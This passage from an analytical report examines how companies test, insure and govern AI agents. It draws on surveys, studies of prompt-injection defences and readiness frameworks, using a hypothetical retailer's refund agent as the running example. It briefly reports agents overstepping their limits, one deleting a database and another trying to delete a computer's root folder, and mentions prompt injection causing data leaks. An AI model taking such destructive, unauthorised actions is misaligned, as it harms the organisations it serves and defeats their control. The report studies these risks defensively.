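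Premiums probably can't follow test results very closely yet. Neither price formulas nor claims records for agents appear to be public, and the losses that matter most are hard to price from tests. At the retailer, 50 unauthorised refunds a month would cost up to $10,000, a predictable expense that would probably fall within the excess, the part of a loss that the client pays. The retailer wants insurance for something like a leak of customers' data. Suppose such a leak would cost $2 million. For an agent with a 1% chance of causing one each year, the average annual loss is $20,000, and for an agent with a 3% chance, it is $60,000. A fair premium for the second agent would be three times as high, but no affordable test can tell the two apart, since even 4,750 clean runs can't rule out dozens of severe cases a month.

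Hard limits, such as the $75,000 daily cap on refunds and the fixed address for emails, are much easier to price. An insurer can check both in an afternoon, so it makes sense for early premiums to depend more on an agent's permissions than on its success rate.

With enough clients, an insurer could also learn from claims. Among 1,000 similar retailers, a 1% annual chance of a leak would produce about 10 claims a year, and a 3% chance about 30. But agents share models, so their failures are less independent than house fires in different towns. If 400 of those retailers used one model and a new form of prompt injection caused leaks at a tenth of them, the insurer would face 40 claims, totalling $80 million, within days. That risk is a good reason for an insurer to limit its total exposure to any one model, or to exclude AI altogether.

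Insurers also have no financial reason to look for harm that rarely leads to claims, such as wrongly refused refunds, so the retailer has to keep measuring such harm itself.

Before launch, the retailer should ask its broker to confirm in writing whether its existing policies cover payments and messages sent by an agent. It should also agree with the insurer what happens to its cover when the supplier replaces the model, since an insurer that priced the policy for one version could otherwise dispute a claim about the next.

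## The gap between safety research and organisational practice

The retailer borrows methods from published research at almost every step. It repeats its test runs, uses clerks' grades to correct its language-model judge, and plants errors to see whether reviewers catch them. Few real companies seem to do all of this. Researchers have also designed defences that hardly any product includes.

### How companies test the agents they run

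The best evidence on current practice comes from *Measuring Agents in Production* (Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues, 2026), for which data were collected between April and November 2025. The researchers interviewed 20 teams, 14 with an agent in full production and six running a final pilot. They also received 306 survey responses from people who build agents, and kept the 86 that described a system in production or a pilot. Respondents could skip any question, so most of the survey results come from far fewer than 86 systems.

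| Practice | Who answered | Result |
|---|---|---|
| The team has no benchmark set, meaning fixed tasks with expected outputs | 20 interviewed teams | 15, or 75% |
| People check whether the agent's outputs are correct | 31 surveyed systems | 23, or 74% |
| A language model judges the outputs | The same 31 systems | 16, or 52% |
| The agent takes at most ten steps before a person intervenes | 60 surveyed systems | 41, or 68% |

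The 31 systems weren't a random sample, and even if they had been, the true share with human checks could be anywhere from about 57% to 86%. The researchers found respondents through events for agent builders, an online course, social media and their own contacts, and most of the interviewed teams were in the Americas. People who attend such events probably know more about evaluation than staff at an average company, so practice elsewhere may be weaker. Pan and colleagues advise against treating the percentages as fixed estimates of how common each practice is.

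The 74% also includes both teams whose experts grade trial outputs during development and teams in which a person approves each action once the agent is in use. Only the grading is pre-deployment evaluation, so the survey doesn't show how many companies tested their agents properly before release.

The 15 teams without a benchmark set still looked for faults, using user feedback, monitoring and A/B tests, in which some users get one version of the agent and others get another. That is reasonable for an agent that drafts text for an expert to correct, but an A/B test of the refund agent would reveal a fault only after the agent had paid the wrong people.

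Two interview studies suggest that companies still closely restrict their agents. Alvanakis Apostolou, Bosch and Holmström Olsson (2026), in *Agentic AI in Industry*, spoke to 16 practitioners at 12 companies about software development. In seven companies, the most advanced use in production was an assistant that helps a programmer. Four had given agents limited tasks such as reviewing code, and one ran several agents together. Four of the 12 were experimenting with more capable systems but had not put them into regular use. Lee, He and colleagues (2026), in *The Perils of Agency*, interviewed 35 developers at IBM and found that they often reduced risk by limiting what their agents could do.

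Neither study repeated the 2025 survey's questions, so we don't know whether the 68% figure has changed. It could well have, because the models the interviewed teams named, such as Claude Opus 4.1 and o3, are now several generations old.

### Defences that exist mostly in papers

In *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent–Human Interaction Problem*, Wang, Li and Tian (2026) compared 59 academic papers with 21 agent products as of April 2026. They sorted the ways people can help keep an agent secure into five categories, and concluded that researchers and companies favour different ones. Some of their headline counts don't match their detailed tables.

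| Category | Papers | Products, by the headline count | Products named in the detailed tables |
|---|---|---|---|
| Limits on the files, tools and networks an agent can reach | 4 | 16 | 16 |
| Approval of actions while the agent runs | 5 | 15 | 13 |
| Written rules for the agent | 13 | 14 | 11 |
| Trust labels on data | 8 | 0 | 0 |
| Comparison of actions with the user's request | 5 | 0 | 0 |

The figure of 14 products with written rules counts Claude Code three times and Cursor twice, because each has several kinds of rule. The five categories contain 30 different papers, not 59. These errors don't change the main pattern, since each of the first three categories still covers more than half of the products.

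With trust labels, the retailer's system would mark a customer's message, and anything the agent derived from it, as untrusted. The payment tool would then reject any amount that carried the mark. This automates the taint tracing that IMDA recommends. The last category in the table, which the paper calls intent anchoring, uses the original request as a reference. If a customer asked only for a delivery date and the agent tried to pay a refund, a second model could judge that the payment didn't serve the request and block it.

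A third system, RTBAS, asks for approval only when an action looks risky. In its developers' experiments, it stopped every targeted attack and reduced usefulness by only 2%. Wang and colleagues found no product that had adopted it. The retailer's $200 limit is a much cruder version of the same idea, but a clerk can understand it and an engineer can test it in an afternoon.

Wang and colleagues' table lists 13 papers on written rules, as many as for the two categories with no products combined. This contradicts their statement that academics study those two categories most heavily. The papers and products differ mainly in how the rules work. In the papers, developers, specialists or language models usually write the rules, and separate code often enforces them. Several products let users write instructions in ordinary language and rely on the model to obey, which is the weakness that PocketOS's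 founder complained about.

The zeros also depend on what Wang and colleagues counted and the sources they used. They exclude Salesforce's platform, which labels data internally, because users can't see the labels. They also exclude defences that involve no human decision. Because they relied on public documentation, they could have missed methods that companies use but don't describe. They also argue that no deployed system trusts a language model alone to judge whether an action is safe. But in 2026 Anthropic made an automated check the default in Claude Code, in place of individual approvals, which suggests that products may be moving towards the automation Wang and colleagues thought they were avoiding.

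### Why the methods don't reach companies

Confidential data explains part of the gap. In the production survey, 69% of systems retrieved confidential or sensitive information, although fewer than 30 respondents answered that question. Researchers can't publish a benchmark made from patients' insurance records, and some of the teams interviewed spent months collecting and labelling their own data. Alvanakis Apostolou and colleagues report that some companies turned to smaller models on their own computers to keep data confidential, and that these performed worse than the large models researchers usually test.

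But a company can test an agent on data it already has, despite secrecy. Five of the 20 interviewed teams built their own benchmarks, one from scratch with experts and four from existing material such as logs and support tickets. The retailer has an archive of refund requests it could use in the same way, and the other 15 teams may have had comparable records.

Companies also say their work is too unusual for standard tests. One interviewed team sells communication agents with different tools and local dialogue for each client, so no single benchmark would suit them all. That is a good reason to distrust a public score, but the methods behind it can still be useful. Pan and colleagues found that teams in human resources, infrastructure and data analysis had arrived at much the same routine. They wrote questions with agreed answers, collected users' interactions and had experts review new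 cases. An insurer could use the same methods as a retailer, though it would need its own test cases.

Slow feedback is a more serious obstacle. A programmer can run new code within seconds, but the team behind an AI insurance agent may learn of an error only when a claim loses money or a patient's approval is late. If slow feedback were the main explanation, coding teams should use benchmarks much more than other teams, but the published results don't compare the two groups. Even in software development, Alvanakis Apostolou and colleagues found that automatic tests could catch faulty code but could not show that code did what the developer wanted. People still had to check that themselves, which became harder as agents produced more code.

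For the retailer, slow feedback is a reason to do more testing before release, especially of refusals, which customers may never challenge.

The work that safeguards require is the explanation for the gap with the strongest direct evidence. Of the 35 IBM developers, 22 described the engineering work needed to reduce risk as a burden. Safeguards add complexity to already complicated systems and need maintenance as attacks change. Twelve developers said that safeguards could make the agent perform worse, ten that the work competed with other business priorities, and nine that they lacked time. Computing costs seem to matter less, since teams in the production study considered the cost of running models negligible next to experts' salaries.

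Part of the gap is a problem of responsibility. Fifteen of the IBM developers treated certain risks as another team's job. One, whose agent handled credit card enquiries, thought regulatory concerns belonged to the organisation and not to "the tech guy". Another depended on a tool with a known vulnerability, but the team that owned the tool had other priorities. A new evaluation method won't help in either case until a manager assigns someone to use it.

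These numbers come from one company, which already had an AI ethics board and software for governing AI. The researchers also recruited only developers who had worked on risks, and who probably cared about them more than average. A company without such people may never do enough work on risks to object to the burden.

It is harder to judge how much researchers' incentives contribute. A new defence with a mathematical guarantee probably makes a better academic paper than a study of why clerks approve too quickly. Wang and colleagues spend part of their paper answering the objection that work on human approval doesn't belong at AI security conferences, which suggests they expected resistance. But none of these studies asked researchers why they chose their topics. Lack of access is at least as plausible a reason, because researchers can't easily study how staff use a company's refund system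 if they have never seen it.

### When "safe" means different things

Kaptein and colleagues cite a 2026 survey by the accountancy firm KPMG in which 75% of leaders at large enterprises named security, compliance and auditability as the most critical requirements for deploying agents. Developers in the production survey had different priorities. Of the 29 respondents who ranked their challenges, 11 put technical performance first, which includes reliability, while five chose compliance and user trust, and one chose transparency and governance.

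The two results are compatible, because a requirement can be essential without being the hardest to meet. But they suggest how a leader and a developer could both call an agent safe and mean different things. *Stop Shipping AI Agents on Faith* (2026) argues that work on evaluation, legal compliance and governance has developed mostly in parallel, and that none of them alone is enough to decide whether to release an agent.

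At the retailer, a lawyer might approve the agent because it tells customers they are dealing with AI, while a safety researcher might reject it because it refunds the wrong items.

Differences in what groups mean by safety can explain why evidence from one group isn't what another group needs, but not why a team has no test set, because even a developer who cares mostly about performance needs one. Compliance can help get testing done. Eleven of the IBM developers prioritised risks that could bring legal or financial penalties, so a compliance officer who insists on measured failure rates may get them sooner than a researcher who recommends them.

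### Perhaps companies are right to keep agents simple

The gap may also be smaller than it looks. Companies may have chosen simple agents because they understand the risks, while researchers prepare for more capable agents that few companies use yet. In the production study, 16 of the 20 interviewed teams had fixed the main sequence of tasks in advance. Only one let its agent explore freely, in a sandbox with strict checks. Six teams gave their agents read-only access. These agents could propose changes but not make them, so they had little need for elaborate defences against unauthorised payments.

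Several teams also had practical reasons to avoid techniques that researchers favour. Fourteen of the 20 used models without further training. Retraining takes a lot of work, and a team may have to repeat it when the supplier releases a new model. A method that improves a benchmark score can therefore still be a poor choice for a company that changes models every few months.

*The Hierarchy of Agentic Capabilities* (2026) gives a related explanation, that companies limited agents' autonomy because models weren't yet reliable enough for long independent work. The paper appeared in January, and models have since become much more capable. If capability was the main constraint, companies should now be loosening their limits, but they should be keeping them if they wanted control for its own sake. Repeating the 2025 survey could help show which explanation is right. Pan and colleagues think that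 human involvement may last as a deliberate design choice.

This argument is convincing for complicated defences. The retailer doesn't need to label every piece of data if its payment tool takes the price from the order and sends money only to the original payment method. Adding a research prototype that solves the same problem less predictably would be a poor use of engineers' time.

The argument is much weaker as a reason not to test. Simple agents are easier to test because they have fewer tools and fewer possible sequences of steps. A single step can also be harmful. PocketOS's agent deleted the database with one request, and the security team caught one IBM developer's agent trying to find and delete a computer's root folder, which contains all its other folders. Lee and colleagues also found that developers lacked reliable ways to check whether their safeguards worked, so some of these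 simple agents may be less constrained than their owners think.

Organisations also face pressure to loosen an agent's constraints once it is useful. Each constraint removes something that users might want, and one IBM developer said that an agent loses value as its tools become more limited. The retailer will face this pressure when customer service asks to raise the $200 limit. If it has never measured the agent's failures at $200, it will have no basis for predicting what would happen at $500.

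### Ways to carry methods across

Shared test software would save companies some engineering work. The AI Verify Foundation in Singapore already develops testing tools, and a public institute has an advantage over a vendor because it doesn't need to sell anything. One IBM developer said it was hard to separate good evaluation tools from "the noise", so even a short list of tools an institute had tried would be useful. The software could repeat runs, record trajectories and calculate how strong the evidence from the results is. The retailer would still have to supply the returns policy, the test cases and the correct answers.

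Researchers who work inside companies can reach systems that outsiders can't. *The Perils of Agency* had several authors at IBM, who could interview people from many product teams. But an internal committee restricted the personal information they could collect, and the three people who coded the interviews were IBM employees at the time, although colleagues outside the company took part in the analysis. Pan and colleagues included authors from IBM and the bank Intesa Sanpaolo, but promised their participants confidentiality and published only combined or anonymous results. Other companies can therefore learn what teams usually do, but not how often any particular agent failed.

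A company could let researchers publish a little more about its agent tests without exposing customers. A retailer, for example, might allow them to publish the test design, the number of runs and the failures by type, but keep the messages and order records private. Other retailers would find this more useful than a general account of good practice.

Incident reports already reach researchers. In *The CASE Framework*, Telukunta, Lilis and Baron (2026) assembled 62 failures of AI agents from public sources, 35 of them from the AI Incident Database. Thirty-seven of the failures happened in 2025 and 11 in the first seven months of 2026. Such a collection is a good source of test cases, but it can't give a failure rate, because nobody knows how many agents ran without an incident. It also favours dramatic failures, such as a deleted database, over those less likely to make the news, such as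 a thousand wrongly refused refunds.

Vague incident reports limit what researchers can learn. Telukunta and colleagues used language models to code the incidents, then repeated the process with a model from another company. The two sets of results differed on 32 of 363 candidate reports, mostly on whether the system was an agent. Resolving these differences increased the collection from 50 incidents to 62. A standard form that recorded the agent's tools, its permissions and the action that caused the harm would prevent many such differences. The retailer's incident reports already contain most of this information, so publishing them would take little extra work.

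### Frameworks that still need a trial

Researchers and consultants have proposed many frameworks for deciding whether an agent is ready to deploy. *CAGE-1* (Sure, 2026) scores agents from 0 to 4 on 12 dimensions, including authority, tool safety and behaviour when something fails. High-risk dimensions should score at least 3, meaning that software enforces the control while the agent runs.

Sure's main example is a finance agent that prepares a $75,000 payment without the extra approval that company policy requires above $50,000. The system should hold the payment, record why, and release it when someone replays the same request with the approval added. This is a sensible test, and the retailer could copy it with a $350 refund. Both versions of the request need testing because a system that blocks every payment would pass on the unapproved one alone.

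The example doesn't show that CAGE-1 works. In one table, the finance agent scores 1 or 2 on most dimensions without the framework's controls and 4 with them. A heading labels the changes an "observed difference", but Sure describes the cases as illustrative, so nobody observed the difference in a real deployment. Sure suggests trying the framework on three to five agents but reports no results from doing so.

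CASE has more evidence behind it, but that evidence is indirect. It divides governance into four layers: the individual agent, interactions among agents, human supervision, and the operation of many agents at scale. CASE reports that its authors have run its controls on large companies' platforms. It also compares the framework with the 62 incidents, 22 software tools and public accounts of 35 deployments. To its credit, it reports that some of its predictions failed. For example, it predicted that human supervision would be the weakest layer, but found that interactions among agents were weaker.

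Their most striking result is that all 35 deployments fell into the lowest of five maturity levels. The scoring method makes this result less surprising than it sounds. Each layer gets a score from 0 to 1, and the overall score gives extra weight to the weakest:

overall score = 0.6 × lowest layer score + 0.4 × average layer score

In 28 of the 35 deployments, three layers scored 0.25 and interactions among agents scored 0. These deployments average 0.1875 across the four layers and have an overall score of 0.075, well below the 0.25 needed for the next level. A company that scored 0 on interactions among agents would get only 0.30 overall, even with perfect scores on the other three layers.

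The researchers based the scores on public documents and counted anything a company hadn't disclosed as absent. But as with the empty fields in the AI Agent Index, undisclosed practices may still exist. The retailer would score zero on all four layers if it published nothing about its limits, trials and alerts. The results are therefore better evidence about what companies disclose than about how they govern agents. Telukunta and colleagues acknowledge that the scores are lower bounds and ask for independent trials in several organisations.

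Neither paper reports a trial in which an organisation adopted its framework and measured whether its agents failed less often. Ali and colleagues' evaluation method has at least been piloted at a bank. Until CAGE-1 and CASE have been tested in a similar way, the retailer can use them as lists of questions, but it shouldn't release an agent because of a high score on either.

A fair trial needn't be expensive. Engineers could plant 20 known faults in a copy of the refund agent, such as a missing login check or a payment tool that accepts the same refund twice. Two teams would then have the same amount of time to find them, one using the retailer's usual process and the other using the new framework. If the first team found 10 faults and the second found 14, the difference could easily be due to chance. Several companies would therefore have to run the trial together, much as Singapore's assurance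 sandbox already pairs deployers with testers. If five companies planted 100 faults in total, and the teams using the framework found 70 while the others found 50, chance would be a much less likely explanation.
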